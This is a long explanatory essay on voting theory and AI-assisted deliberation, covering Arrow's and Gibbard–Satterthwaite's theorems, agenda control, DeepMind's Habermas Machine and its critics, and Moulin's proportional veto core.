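Rankings don't record how strongly people feel, so an obvious remedy is to collect scores. Arrow had anticipated this and objected that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense. If the 45 residents in the town simply use bigger numbers, giving the no-change option 20 and the limits 8, no change now wins with a total of 900, against 690 for the limits and 550 for the ban. Yet their ranking and the relative size of the gaps between options are the same as before. The choices a resident makes alone can't settle whether that resident's 10 equals a neighbour's 10 or 20.

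Doubling someone's scores doesn't change which option the Nash rule picks, because it multiplies every option's product by the same amount. But the choice does depend on where each person's zero lies. If the 45 added 100 to all their scores, the gaps between the options and the order of the totals would stay the same, but the Nash rule would switch from the limits to the ban. A system that uses the rule therefore needs a definition of zero, such as "no better than today" or "the worst outcome I can imagine".

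Sen proved in 1970 that measuring the strength of each person's preferences separately doesn't escape Arrow's theorem. If a resident scores two options 10 and 4, and the unit and zero of that resident's scale are arbitrary, then 10 and 9 would describe the same preferences, and so would 1,000 and 0. A rule that has to treat all these versions alike, and can look only at the two options it is comparing, can use only the fact that the first score is higher. That is a ranking, so Arrow's theorem still applies. Scores help only if they can also be compared between people. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider such comparisons the most promising way out of the theorem.

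Comparing people's well-being isn't the only way to avoid the theorem. The Borda rule avoids it without such comparisons by dropping the fifth condition. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) accepts that the old claim that social choice requires comparisons of welfare is false on a narrow reading, but defends a broader version.

Grading options instead of ranking them is another way around Arrow's theorem, but it works only if people mean roughly the same thing by each grade. Residents could call each option excellent, good, acceptable or poor, and the option with the highest middle grade would win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that, with an odd number of people, this rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. Arrow said in a 2012 interview that grading changes the nature of voting. But if one resident calls anything short of disaster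 acceptable and another reserves the word for near-perfection, the grades hold no more information than rankings, and a similar theorem applies.

Using a language model to predict everyone's scores doesn't remove this difficulty, even though all the numbers come from one source and are on one scale. The model's predictions determine how one person's preferences compare with another's, without anyone having decided how they should. If the model gives higher numbers to people who write forcefully, the totals will favour them, and a council that sees only the totals won't notice.

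### When honesty doesn't pay

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone answers truthfully. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed separately in the 1970s that doing so is not always in a voter's interest. Their theorem covers voting rules that take people's rankings and name one winner without using chance. If three or more options can win and people may rank them in any order, then either one voter is a dictator or somebody can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking. The handbook chapter *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* sets out the theorem formally.

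The theorem doesn't imply that lying always works. Under majority rule, the 45 can't stop the ban with any ranking, because 55 residents put it first. They can stop it under the Borda rule if as few as 11 of them claim that the limits are their favourite. When critics raised this weakness, Borda reportedly answered that his scheme was for honest people.

Scores have the same problem. If the 45 each report 5 instead of 4 for the limits, the limits win by 555 to 550, and the 45 get an option they value at 4 instead of one they value at 0. The limits would also win if just seven of them reported 10 and the rest reported 4.

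The 55 can exaggerate too, by reporting 0 for the limits. If every resident gives 10 to the options they find acceptable and 0 to the rest, the ban wins by 550 to 450. The scores then no longer contain any information about how strongly residents prefer one option to another, which was the reason for collecting them.

Changing the form of the question doesn't avoid this problem. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived the voting result from a more general one about any procedure in which people act and an outcome follows. Unless the procedure is trivial, it cannot guarantee that each participant has one action that is best whatever the others do. This applies when residents write paragraphs and a model returns a proposal, provided the same paragraphs always lead to the same proposal. A resident who suspects that the proposal will be a midpoint between residents' positions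 has a reason to describe a more extreme position than they hold, though experiments would be needed to show whether people do this with drafting models.

Randomness helps, but it always has a drawback. If the town drew one resident's ballot at random and adopted its first choice, nobody could gain by lying. But the ban would have a 55% chance of winning and no change a 45% chance, and the limits, the only option that nobody puts last, would never win.

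Groups can find ways to manipulate a vote that single voters miss. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) proves that, given enough options, every rule that always elects an option ranked first by more than half the voters is open to group manipulations that are easy to spot. Because preferences in the three-way town form a circle, at least 66 residents prefer the same alternative to whichever option wins. If they all agree to rank that alternative first, the rule has to elect it.

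### The power to set the agenda

Councils and committees usually vote on one proposal against another, then on the winner against the next. Whoever decides which proposals come up, and in what order, has agenda power. In the three-way town, a chair with this power can get any of the three outcomes by bringing it up last. If the first vote is between the ban and the limits, the ban wins and then loses to no change. If it is between no change and the ban, no change wins and then loses to the limits. If it is between the limits and no change, the limits win and then lose to the ban.

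With more than one policy dimension, such circles almost always exist. The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved this in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976) for voters who prefer whichever proposal is closer to their ideal, and in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) for a much wider range of preferences. Except in the rare cases where one policy beats or ties with all others, a series of majority votes can lead from almost any policy to almost any other. A chair who chooses which proposals are voted on, and in what order, can therefore reach nearly any outcome, including one that everybody likes less than the starting point.

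For example, suppose three neighbourhoods of equal size share a £90,000 bus budget. Each starts with £30,000 and wants as much of the budget as possible for itself.

1. The chair proposes £45,000 each for the first two and nothing for the third. The first two vote yes.
2. The chair proposes £60,000 for the first, nothing for the second and £30,000 for the third. The first and third vote yes.
3. The chair proposes £88,000 for the first, £2,000 for the second and nothing for the third. The first and second vote yes.
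4. The chair proposes nothing for the first, £3,000 for the second and £1,000 for the third, with the other £86,000 left unspent. The second and third vote yes.

A two-thirds majority supports every step. A chair from the first neighbourhood would stop after the third vote. After the fourth, all three neighbourhoods are far worse off than under the equal split.

Real chairs have less freedom than this. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, point out that the chair in McKelvey's argument knows everyone's preferences, can add as many proposals as needed, and faces people who vote for whatever they like better at each step, however slight the difference. They also show that majority votes pull policy towards the centre of opinion. A median line divides the space of policies so that no more than half the voters' ideal points lie on either side.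 The yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line. It marks the middle of opinion, and its size measures how far the voters are from having one unbeatable policy. When the yolk is small, moving policy away from the centre takes a long series of votes or wild swings between opposite sides. The chair is also limited if the existing policy always enters the last vote, because only something a majority prefers can then replace it.

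Earlier work found that voters who think ahead can protect themselves by ruling out many outcomes when the chair has to announce the whole agenda in advance. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, showed that this protection largely disappears when the chair can choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote.

Their example has four policies, W, X, Y and Z. The chair likes them in that order, and Z is the current policy. A majority prefers Y to Z, another prefers X to Y, and another prefers W to X. The chair has three rounds and proposes Y, then X, then W. Voters in the first round can foresee this, and they know that if they reject Y, the chair can still use the remaining two rounds to move them from Z to X. They are therefore choosing between ending at W and ending at X, and a majority prefers W, so they accept Y. Three voters can have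 rankings that fit this pattern and still all prefer Z, the policy they gave up, to W. They can't keep Z because none of them can bind the group to reject the later proposals.

Ali and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds, the chair always gets her favourite policy if one condition holds: every other policy has an alternative that she and a majority both prefer to it. In the standard model of policy as a point in space, this condition almost always holds with three or more dimensions and usually fails with one or two. A chair who faces a simple question can therefore gain by bundling it with others, even settled ones. Adding side payments also satisfies the condition, and under simple majority rule three rounds are then enough. Other researchers found that the chair has less power when talks can go on for ever. These results assume ideally rational voters who know one another's preferences,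 and residents of an actual town are less rational and less well informed.

Experiments provide some support for this. Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, started from a real case, in which a large flying club they belonged to was voting on the size and make-up of its aircraft fleet. They concluded that, within a range of circumstances, controlling the agenda alone seems to be enough to control a group's decision. In the follow-up, *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), the effect was clear in experiments where committee members could hardly talk to one another, but less well established elsewhere. Residents who judge drafts alone on their phones are more like the committees whose members could hardly talk.

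### When a model can write more options

All these results assume a fixed list of options, and a drafting model can add to that list. The town gains whenever somebody finds a draft like D, the ban with permits. D raises the highest available total from 550 to 575, and the 45 value it at 3, compared with 0 for an outright ban. If everyone valued a draft at 10, there would be no disagreement left to resolve.

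Usually no such draft exists, because the residents want different things from the same street. Somebody then still has to choose between rules. In the generative query that Fish and colleagues defined, they do this by setting *r*, the number of people the draft has to please. With the original three options and *r* at 55, the query returns the ban, because its 55th-highest score is 10. With *r* at 56, it returns the limits, because the 56th-highest score is 0 for the ban and 4 for the limits. More drafts don't help majority rule reach a compromise either, because no new text can beat the ban as long as 55 residents rate it 10, the top of the scale.

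Longer lists can also make majority circles more common. Berchenko and Liu (2026), in *On the Cardinality of the Smith Set Under Impartial Culture*, studied a fixed, odd number of voters who rank options at random. As the number of options grows, the chance that a single majority circle includes all of them approaches one. With three voters, the chance that this doesn't happen eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of options, so four times as many drafts roughly halve it. In such a circle, head-to-head votes can't rule out any draft, and a chain of majorities leads from any draft to any other, as in McKelvey's theorem. But people don't rank drafts at random. Opinions on traffic have a structure, and drafts from one model tend to resemble one another, so the result is a reason for caution about long lists but doesn't show how likely such a circle is in any particular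 town.

Near-duplicate options cause a different problem. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that models produce many versions of the same answer that differ only in wording, and that these can change the winner under the Borda rule. As an extreme case, suppose the 55/45 town's list includes a reworded copy of one option, which everyone ranks just below the original. The list now has four options, so a first place is worth 3 points.

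- If the model adds a copy of "no change", no change wins with 190 points to 165 for the ban.
- A copy of the limits makes the limits win, by 200 to 165.
- A copy of the ban leaves the ban in front, with 210.

Whichever option appears twice wins, even though no resident has changed their mind. Under the Schulze rule, the ban wins in all three cases, because 55 residents still prefer it to everything else. This is a good reason to prefer such rules when a model supplies the options.

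Training a language model may apply the Borda rule even if nobody chose it. Developers commonly train language models using a second model, which learns to score answers from people's choices between pairs of them. Halpern and colleagues explain that, under idealised conditions, this scoring model ranks answers exactly as the Borda rule would. It therefore favours widely acceptable answers over ones that a narrower majority strongly supports, which critics of the rule argue rewards blandness. A drafting model trained this way may lean towards inoffensive text before any resident has voted.

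*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews attempts to use machine learning to find better rules than theorists have designed. Impossibility theorems concern the worst case, and a learned rule might do well on the preferences that people actually have. Developers can also train it to keep "regret" low, which is the most that anyone could gain by misreporting their preferences. But measuring regret requires a search for profitable lies, and a weak search misses some of them. Rules that seemed to resist misreporting in training have failed under stronger attacks or on unfamiliar data. Like any other rule, a learned rule weighs one group's loss against another's gain, but its training objective sets those weights less visibly than an explicit formula would.

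The power over the agenda grows because no resident can read thousands of possible drafts. A person or program has to cut them to a shortlist, and a draft that isn't on it can't win under any rule. *Propose or Vote* (2025) suggests sharing this power. Each member of the group chooses either to propose or to vote. If two people choose to propose, the rest vote between their proposals, and if more than two do, a lottery picks two of them. The procedure has equilibria that produce the Condorcet winner when there is one. In a town that uses a drafting model, residents could write their proposals with the model's help, and the two put to a vote would be chosen by lottery rather than by the model's operator.

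## Writing one statement for a whole group: the Habermas Machine

A system can choose one draft from a long list by predicting how each member of a group would vote on the drafts, counting the predicted votes and showing people the winner. Google DeepMind published one system of this kind in 2022 and a more elaborate one, the Habermas Machine, in 2024. Both produce group statements, not policy proposals.

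### Training a model to win approval

Developers usually fine-tune a language model to suit a typical user, which helps little when users disagree. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, instead trained one to write statements that a whole group could agree with. People wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to tax sugary drinks or renationalise the railways. A model with 70 billion parameters wrote candidate statements, and the participants rated how far they agreed with each. The researchers used these ratings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much a person would agree with a statement, given that person's written opinion.

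To write for a new group, the system generates several candidate statements, predicts how much each member will agree with each one, and returns the candidate with the highest group score. Someone has to choose the formula that combines the predictions into that score. Bakker and colleagues tried a range of formulas, from utilitarian to egalitarian, and measured no difference in how people received the results.

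That is surprising, because these two rules picked different traffic plans for the town of 100 residents. The most likely explanation is that the drafts were too similar. They all came from one model trained to please the whole group, so the list probably contained nothing as divisive as the car ban. The choice of rule could still matter a lot if the list included such options.

People preferred the system's statements more than 70% of the time over those of models that had only been given instructions, and more than 65% of the time over the best human-written opinions. But the people who wrote those opinions were speaking for themselves, so the second result doesn't show that the system could beat a person trying to speak for the group.

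Bakker and colleagues also tested whether the system was using everyone's opinions or just writing agreeable prose. They left some members' opinions out of the input without telling anyone. Those members were more likely to disagree with the resulting statement, so the opinions did affect the text.

### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, kept the two models but made two main changes, replacing the group score with a simulated election and letting people criticise the winning statement. The system is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher whose work on how citizens reason together shaped deliberative democracy. A session on one question takes about 15 minutes.

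1. Each member of the group, which usually has five, spends five minutes writing an opinion in private. The average opinion has 65 words.
2. A fine-tuned version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022 with 70 billion parameters, writes 16 drafts of a group statement.
3. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters predicts how each member would rank the 16 drafts.
4. The Schulze rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The system repeats the drafting and the election several times, so that people have several winners to compare.
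5. The members rate and rank these winners, and the Schulze rule picks one from their real votes.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of that statement.
7. The system writes new drafts from the opinions, the first statement and the critiques, and holds new simulated elections. The members rank the revised winners.
8. The members choose between the best first statement and the best revised one.

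The reward model learned from earlier participants' rankings, which the researchers broke up into pairs. If it gives draft *a* a score of *r*ₐ for a certain person and draft *b* a score of *r*_b, the chance that the person prefers *a* is

P(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*ₐ − *r*_b)))

If two drafts have equal scores, a member is equally likely to prefer either one. A lead of 1 means about a 73% chance of preferring the higher-scoring draft, and a lead of 3 means about 95%. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Training adjusts the scores until these percentages fit the choices that people made. The system then keeps only the order of each member's drafts, so a member with strong predicted preferences gets no more weight than anyone else.

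The Schulze rule can pick a winner even when majorities form a circle, as in the three-way town. It compares chains of majorities and gives each chain the strength of its weakest link. In that town, each link in the chain from the ban through the limits to no change has 67 votes, and the direct majority for no change over the ban has only 66, so the ban ranks above no change. The ban also ranks above the limits, with a chain strength of 67 to 66, and wins. In effect, the rule drops the narrowest of the three majorities. As the Borda examples showed, it also resists near-copies of the same draft, which matters when one model writes all 16.

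In a group of five, however, three members who agree can outvote the other two on every pair of drafts. The election therefore doesn't give a minority the formal protection that the proportional veto core offers. Any protection must come from the drafts and the critiques.

### Against human mediators

Tessler and colleagues collected training data and ran seven experiments with a total of 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 or privatise the National Health Service, came from a pool of about 5,500. Chinchilla had generated candidate questions from 175 examples, and the researchers removed candidates likely to provoke offensive comments.

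To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. Mediators were trained and earned a bonus for each of their statements that the group liked best. The other members then compared one statement by the mediator with one by the machine, without a round of critiques. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time.

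That is a modest lead over amateur mediators, and the experiment didn't include professionals. The machine wrote each statement in seconds, though, while the amateurs took several minutes.

The machine's statements also averaged 126 words, compared with 105 for the mediators', even though the researchers had tried in several pilots to get mediators to write more. Length affected how participants ranked and rated statements, so it may explain part of the machine's lead. After the researchers adjusted for length, participants still reported personally agreeing more strongly with the machine's statements.

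Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, rated the statements on nine qualities. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less illogical than the mediators', better at capturing the majority's view and less like one writer's own opinion. Their ratings of the two did not differ significantly on whether a statement was a fair summary, included the minority's view or was polarising. The summary printed with the paper nevertheless lists perceived fairness among the machine's advantages. These ratings support a narrower claim, that the machine's statements sounded less partisan.

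### What the critiques add

In three further rounds of testing, 1,692 people in 349 groups went through the full procedure. At the end, they preferred the revised statement to the first one in 68%, 64% and 66% of cases. The tests included topics that the researchers had kept out of the training data.

The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, an essay by several of the system's developers, the simulated election contributed most to the high endorsement. Choosing well among many drafts raised approval more than training the model to write better ones did.

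Participants preferred the revised statements at least partly because of what the critiques said, and not only because they had worked on the critiques and seen the revised statement last. Tessler and colleagues tested this with another 245 people in 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques and then ranked new statements, but only some of the statements came from a version of the system that had received the critiques. Participants ranked those statements higher, although they had put in the same effort whichever statement they were judging. The difference held after adjusting for length.

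### Whether groups become less divided

Before and after each session, participants rated how far they agreed with a position on each question, such as "taxes are too high". The researchers measured a group's agreement as the gap between the two sides:

group agreement = | share who agree − share who disagree |

A group's score is the majority's share minus the minority's, so a four-to-one split scores 60 percentage points and a three-to-two split scores 20. After using the machine, groups scored about 8 points higher on average. One person switching from the minority to the majority in a three-to-two group adds 40 points, so the average increase is equivalent to one such switch in every five groups. In the first of the three rounds of testing, the share of groups in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

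A comparison experiment tested whether reading other people's opinions could have caused this without any mediation. In it, 372 people in 75 groups rated one another's opinions instead of group statements, and their agreement showed no clear change (an estimated fall of half a point, well within chance). The difference between these groups and the mediated groups was statistically significant.

Members of this group read and rated paragraphs but couldn't answer one another, and unlike the machine's users they wrote no critiques. The comparison is therefore narrower than the paper's summary suggests when it says they "directly exchanged views". The experiment shows that the mediated procedure brings people closer together than reading does, but it doesn't show how the machine compares with a conversation.

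The effect does not seem to depend on AI either. When Tessler and colleagues looked at the rounds in which a human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's, they found similar convergence. This exploratory analysis suggests that opinions converge because somebody hears each person privately and then offers a text that most of them like. Professional mediators call this process caucus mediation.

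### What happens to the minority

Groups began with some disagreement in 803 of the 1,047 rounds of discussion in the main experiments. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. Opinion therefore drifted towards the majority overall, but the text of the statements moved towards the minority.

To measure this, the researchers turned each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, as in the comparison of Habermolt's opinions. For each question they embedded a plain yes ("I agree, we should raise taxes") and a plain no, and drew a line between them. The position of any other text *x* on that line is

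*p*(*x*) = (*x* − *n*) · (*y* − *n*) / |*y* − *n*|²

where *y* and *n* are the embeddings of the yes and the no. The result is 0 for a text at the no end and 1 for a text at the yes end. They then asked what mixture of majority and minority opinions would best account for the position of each group statement.

In the first statements, minority opinions had a weight of 0.29, equal to the minority's average share of the group. In the revised statements, the weight rose to 0.36. If the majority's opinions average 0.8 on the line and the minority's average 0.3, a first statement would lie at about 0.655 and a revised one at 0.62. The critiques would have moved the text towards the minority by 7% of the distance between the two sides.

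Tessler and colleagues concluded that the machine avoids a "tyranny of the majority", yet outside raters found no significant difference between the machine and human mediators in whether statements included the minority's view. These findings are compatible because the raters judged statements from the experiment without critiques, and the machine's statements gave minorities extra weight only after critiques. Nobody compared revised statements by the machine with revised statements by people, so the evidence shows that critiques help a minority shift the machine's text, but not that the machine includes minorities better than a human mediator would.

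The measure is also rough. Positions on the yes–no line had a correlation of 0.64 with the participants' own ratings, so they accounted for about 41% of the variation in those ratings. And a position doesn't record a person's reasons. If two residents oppose a street closure because they can't walk from the bus stop to the pharmacy, a revised statement could move towards them by sounding less enthusiastic about the closure, without mentioning the pharmacy.

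The AI mediator in Jarrett and colleagues' experiments tended to disregard unusual criticisms. Dissent may therefore influence the text mainly when several people raise the same objection. A single resident with an unusual problem has less influence than the average weight of 0.36 suggests.

### A citizens' assembly in three hours

Most participants came from an online platform that recruits people for paid studies. To get a more representative sample, the researchers also worked with the Sortition Foundation, which recruits members of citizens' assemblies by lottery. It found 200 people who together matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023, and all the groups discussed the same nine questions.

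Participants endorsed the statements about as much as in the earlier experiments, and group agreement rose by a similar amount. Because every group had the same questions, the researchers could also check whether separate groups moved in the same direction, which they did on five questions.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
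| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was stronger for prisons and asylum than for the other three issues. Opinions on Brexit didn't change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in people's ratings could have been due to chance.

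If groups that never meet shift their opinions in the same direction, they may have found the same good arguments, or the machine may have pushed them all that way. To test the second possibility, Tessler and colleagues counted how often the machine's statements were closer to "yes" than the group's middle opinion was. Groups that received more of these statements didn't move significantly further towards "yes".

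This result does not rule out bias in the AI as a cause of the shifts, although the paper's summary presents it as doing so. The estimated effect was in the direction that bias would produce, though it could easily have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.15). The test would also miss bias in a statement that lies exactly at the group's midpoint but gives one side better arguments. No comparison group discussed the nine questions without the machine, so some of the shifts may have come from spending an hour thinking about them.

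The event also left out much of what a citizens' assembly does. Participants heard no experts and did no fact-finding, and they spent three hours on nine questions, while Oxfordshire's assembly spent 45 hours on one. The machine doesn't keep a discussion on topic or check facts, so if most of a group believes something false about asylum law, the statement may repeat it in clear, impartial-sounding prose.

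### Larger groups and newer models

The experiments tested groups of up to five discussants, a size at which human mediators can still compete. A model that can process a thousand opinions at once could in principle write a statement for a thousand people, but the developers warn in their essay that optimising for endorsement in a crowd might produce short, bland statements. Such statements would also be hard to check, because nobody can easily read a thousand opinions to find out whether the model made some of them up.

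The essay proposes starting with small groups. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would then combine these statements in groups of ten, and combine the ten results into one, producing 111 statements in all. Residents could read the statements at every level and see where a point disappeared. But the later rounds would work only from the earlier statements, so an objection that every table's statement left out would be lost unless somebody noticed and restored it. The developers describe the idea as untested.

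Chinchilla is now a very old model, and it is unclear how the results would change with a current one. In 2024, the developers compared their system with a version that used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer DeepMind model, with instructions but no fine-tuning. The original system did better. The essay credits the reward model, which was trained on thousands of real rankings to predict what people with a given opinion tend to prefer. Gemini had not been trained on those rankings. A general improvement in language models might therefore help less than one would expect, unless developers also collect new preferences. But Gemini 1.5 Pro is several generations old, so the comparison doesn't show how today's models would perform with or without such training.

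Habermolt uses more recent models, but it isn't a replication of the Habermas Machine because agents write the opinions. Low and colleagues point out that in the Habermas Machine, people write their own opinions and submit critiques within a fixed round. Habermolt's results therefore can't confirm or overturn the 56% and the 8 points.

### Whether agreement is the right goal

The newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported in April 2025 that Habermas thought the researchers had misunderstood his theory and that the company seemed to be using his name for promotion. He had never approved its use, according to the European Cultural Foundation's *The Public Thinker and the Private Platform* (2025). The blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025) records DeepMind's reply that it did not intend to attach his name to any future project or service.

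Tessler and colleagues credit Habermas with the idea that agreement emerges when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that this gets the role of agreement wrong. For Habermas, people who argue in good faith must be open to agreeing, since otherwise they are only trying to get their way. This openness is a condition for the discussion, but agreement is not its purpose. A discussion can succeed even if everyone still disagrees, provided they have tested their claims against one another, and any conclusion stays open to challenge.

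On this view, the machine is built for the wrong goal. It always returns a statement, so a session cannot end with the finding that the two sides are irreconcilable. Participants only write and judge texts, and they do so alone, so nobody has to defend an opinion to someone who rejects it. The system also takes people's preferences as already formed, although much of the purpose of deliberation is to form them.

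In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but raises similar doubts about using it to generate consensus, including what kind of agreement it produces and whose moral views it can include. A commentary in Communications of the ACM accepts the experiments' statistics but questions whether isolated people writing to a machine are deliberating at all. The benefits of meeting include respect, trust and empathy between participants, which the experiments didn't measure. In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) add that such tools sideline collective actors. A residents' association or a trade union cannot take part in a procedure that accepts only paragraphs written by individuals.

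Some of these criticisms fit the machine better than others. Palomo Hernández calls the machine's standard of fairness utilitarian. That was true of the preferred formula in the 2022 system but not of the Schulze rule, which does not add up people's welfare. He also objects that the designers and their model chose the topics, but concedes that a town could use the machine on its own questions. The complaint that participants never answer one another is harder to answer, because private input is central to the design. Private input also lets people write what they think when they would keep quiet in a meeting or say what their neighbours want to hear.

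In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) turns the objection into a question that an experiment could answer. People might rank a statement highly because they reasoned their way to common ground, or because the model found wording vague or skilful enough for everybody to accept. Both explanations fit the published results, so Flechtner calls the results "underdetermined" rather than wrong.

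The proposed remedy is the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists have used in 19 studies of human deliberation. Participants rate a list of considerations, such as "shops depend on drivers", and rank the policy options. For every pair of participants, researchers calculate how similar their ratings of the considerations are (*ρ*_C) and how similar their policy rankings are (*ρ*_P), both as correlations. The index is

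DRI = 1 − 2 × the average over all pairs of | *ρ*_C − *ρ*_P |

Two residents who rank the traffic plans almost identically (0.9) but share hardly any reasons (0.1) have a gap of 0.8, which gives an index of −0.6. Two residents who disagree equally about the reasons and the plans (−0.5 on both) score the maximum of 1, because their dispute over policy follows from a dispute they both understand. The index should rise during a session if the machine helps people reason together. If it only finds acceptable wording, approval could rise while the index stays the same.

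The existing data hint both that the machine put people's existing views into better words and that it changed those views. In 60.3% of rounds, participants reported that their view hadn't changed, and in 30.1% that it had moved closer to the group's. Yet in two thirds of rounds they chose the final group statement over their own original paragraph as the best expression of what they now thought. For many of them, the statement apparently expressed an opinion they already held better than their own paragraph did, or was broad enough to cover it. But the more a participant endorsed the final statement, the more that person's later ratings reflected what the other members had thought at the start, and better wording alone would not obviously have that effect.

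Flechtner also has newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, deliberate in groups of five on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. The models were about as polite as people and justified their views about as much, but even with detailed instructions their index rose by only 0.029, compared with 0.099 in the human assemblies. Their opinions also started out only about a third as far apart as people's. This counts against letting AI representatives deliberate in people's place. It is less relevant to the Habermas Machine, where people write the opinions and critiques and the model only drafts the group's statements.

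The developers reply in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that critics expect too much finality from the statements. They intend the machine's outputs as proposals that people can criticise, refine, approve or reject, not as binding policy. They take their sense of "common ground" from linguistics, where it means what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they believe it deeply. A statement can therefore record that the group agrees on more buses and disagrees about the closure, and the group can use that to set the agenda for its next meeting.

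This answers the objection that the machine closes a debate for good, but not the objection that participants never argue with one another. It also describes a freer procedure than the one in the experiments, where participants could criticise a statement and choose between two versions but couldn't rewrite a sentence themselves or reject both versions. The simulated elections also favour drafts that many people will rank highly, and it is uncertain how often a frank account of a disagreement would beat a smoother text.

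In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) proposes writing these freedoms into the rules. Every draft would have to include at least one minority critique and list the conflicts it leaves unresolved. Each clause would link to the contributions behind it. To check a link, the system would remove a contribution and regenerate the clause to see whether it changed. Participants could challenge a clause that misrepresented them, and no statement would count as the group's view until they had ratified it, with a right of veto. The design has no results yet. It would probably lower the approval scores that the Habermas Machine was built to raise, since people like a statement less when it reminds them of what they still disagree about.

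## Giving minorities a veto in proportion to their size

If every participant can veto a group statement, one person in a thousand can block it. The Schulze rule, which picks the Habermas Machine's statements, has the opposite fault: a majority that agrees can outvote everyone else, as the 55 do to get their car ban in the 55/45 town. The machine's revised statements moved towards minority opinions, but *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) points out that this was an average over many groups, which guarantees nothing to the minority in any particular group.

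One suggestion is to choose drafts by the proportional veto core, a principle the economist Hervé Moulin worked out in 1981. It lets each group rule out a share of the options roughly as large as its share of the voters.

### What a group can block

The principle grew out of a simpler procedure, which *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) traces to Dennis Mueller's work of 1978. Each voter adds one proposal to a list that includes the status quo, and the voters then take turns striking out the remaining option they like least. The one option left is nobody's last choice. But the result can depend on who goes first, and the list must have exactly one more option than there are voters. Moulin solved both problems by giving the vetoes to groups of voters.

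Suppose a group makes up a share *s* of the voters. It blocks an option *x* if there is a set of options *S* such that every member prefers everything in *S* to *x*, and

weight(*S*) > 1 − *s* + ε

On a short list, each option can have the same weight. The tolerance ε makes blocking harder, and it can be zero for now. The options that no group blocks form the core. With three equally weighted options in the 55/45 town:

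- The 45 prefer both the limits and no change to the ban. Together these weigh 2/3, which is more than 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, so the 45 block the ban.
- The 55 prefer the ban and the limits to no change. These also weigh 2/3, and the 55 need only 0.45, so they block no change.
- Nobody can block the limits. The 55 prefer only the ban to them, and its weight of 1/3 falls short of 0.45. The 45 prefer only no change, and 1/3 falls short of 0.55.

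Only the limits remain. If the town splits 70/30 instead, the 30% can't block the ban, because that takes a weight above 0.70 and they have only 2/3. The 70% can now block the limits, because that takes a weight above 0.30 and they have 1/3, so only the ban remains. With three options, a minority needs more than a third of the voters to block its worst option.

Members of a blocking group must all prefer the same set of options. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2025) shows that without this requirement, voters could block every option. Suppose one voter ranks the ban first, the limits second and no change last, and another ranks them in reverse. Each can block their own last choice. Without the requirement, they could also jointly block the limits, since each prefers something else, and nothing would be left. Moulin proved that at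 least one option always survives under the original definition. He also proved that no other veto rule that treats all voters alike can rule out more options and still guarantee that one survives.

The guarantee holds whatever the other voters report, so nothing the 55 say can save the ban. Either group gets a worse result if it pretends to hate the compromise. If the 55 falsely rank the limits last, they block the limits, the 45 still block the ban, and no change wins. If the 45 falsely rank the limits last, the ban wins. Lying can help in other cases, though. Ianovski and Kondratev show that a computer can quickly find a useful false ranking for a voter who judges the surviving options by the worst of them.

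Whether a large minority should have this power depends on the decision. Ianovski and Kondratev imagine 60 people who rank three options *a*, *b*, *c* and 40 who rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. If the options are candidates for president, there is a good case for *a*, because 60% of the public would constantly challenge *b*'s initiatives. If they are meeting times, choosing *a* leaves the hall half empty. If they are terms for ending an armed conflict, choosing *a* is unlikely to stop the violence. The core picks *b* in all three cases. A traffic plan resembles each case in some ways, so a council would have to argue for the rule before using it.

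### What the veto costs

When many voters rank a few options at random, the core keeps half of the options on average, according to Ianovski and Kondratev. A council therefore needs another rule to choose among the remaining options. Chooi and colleagues suggest taking the one with the highest Borda score.

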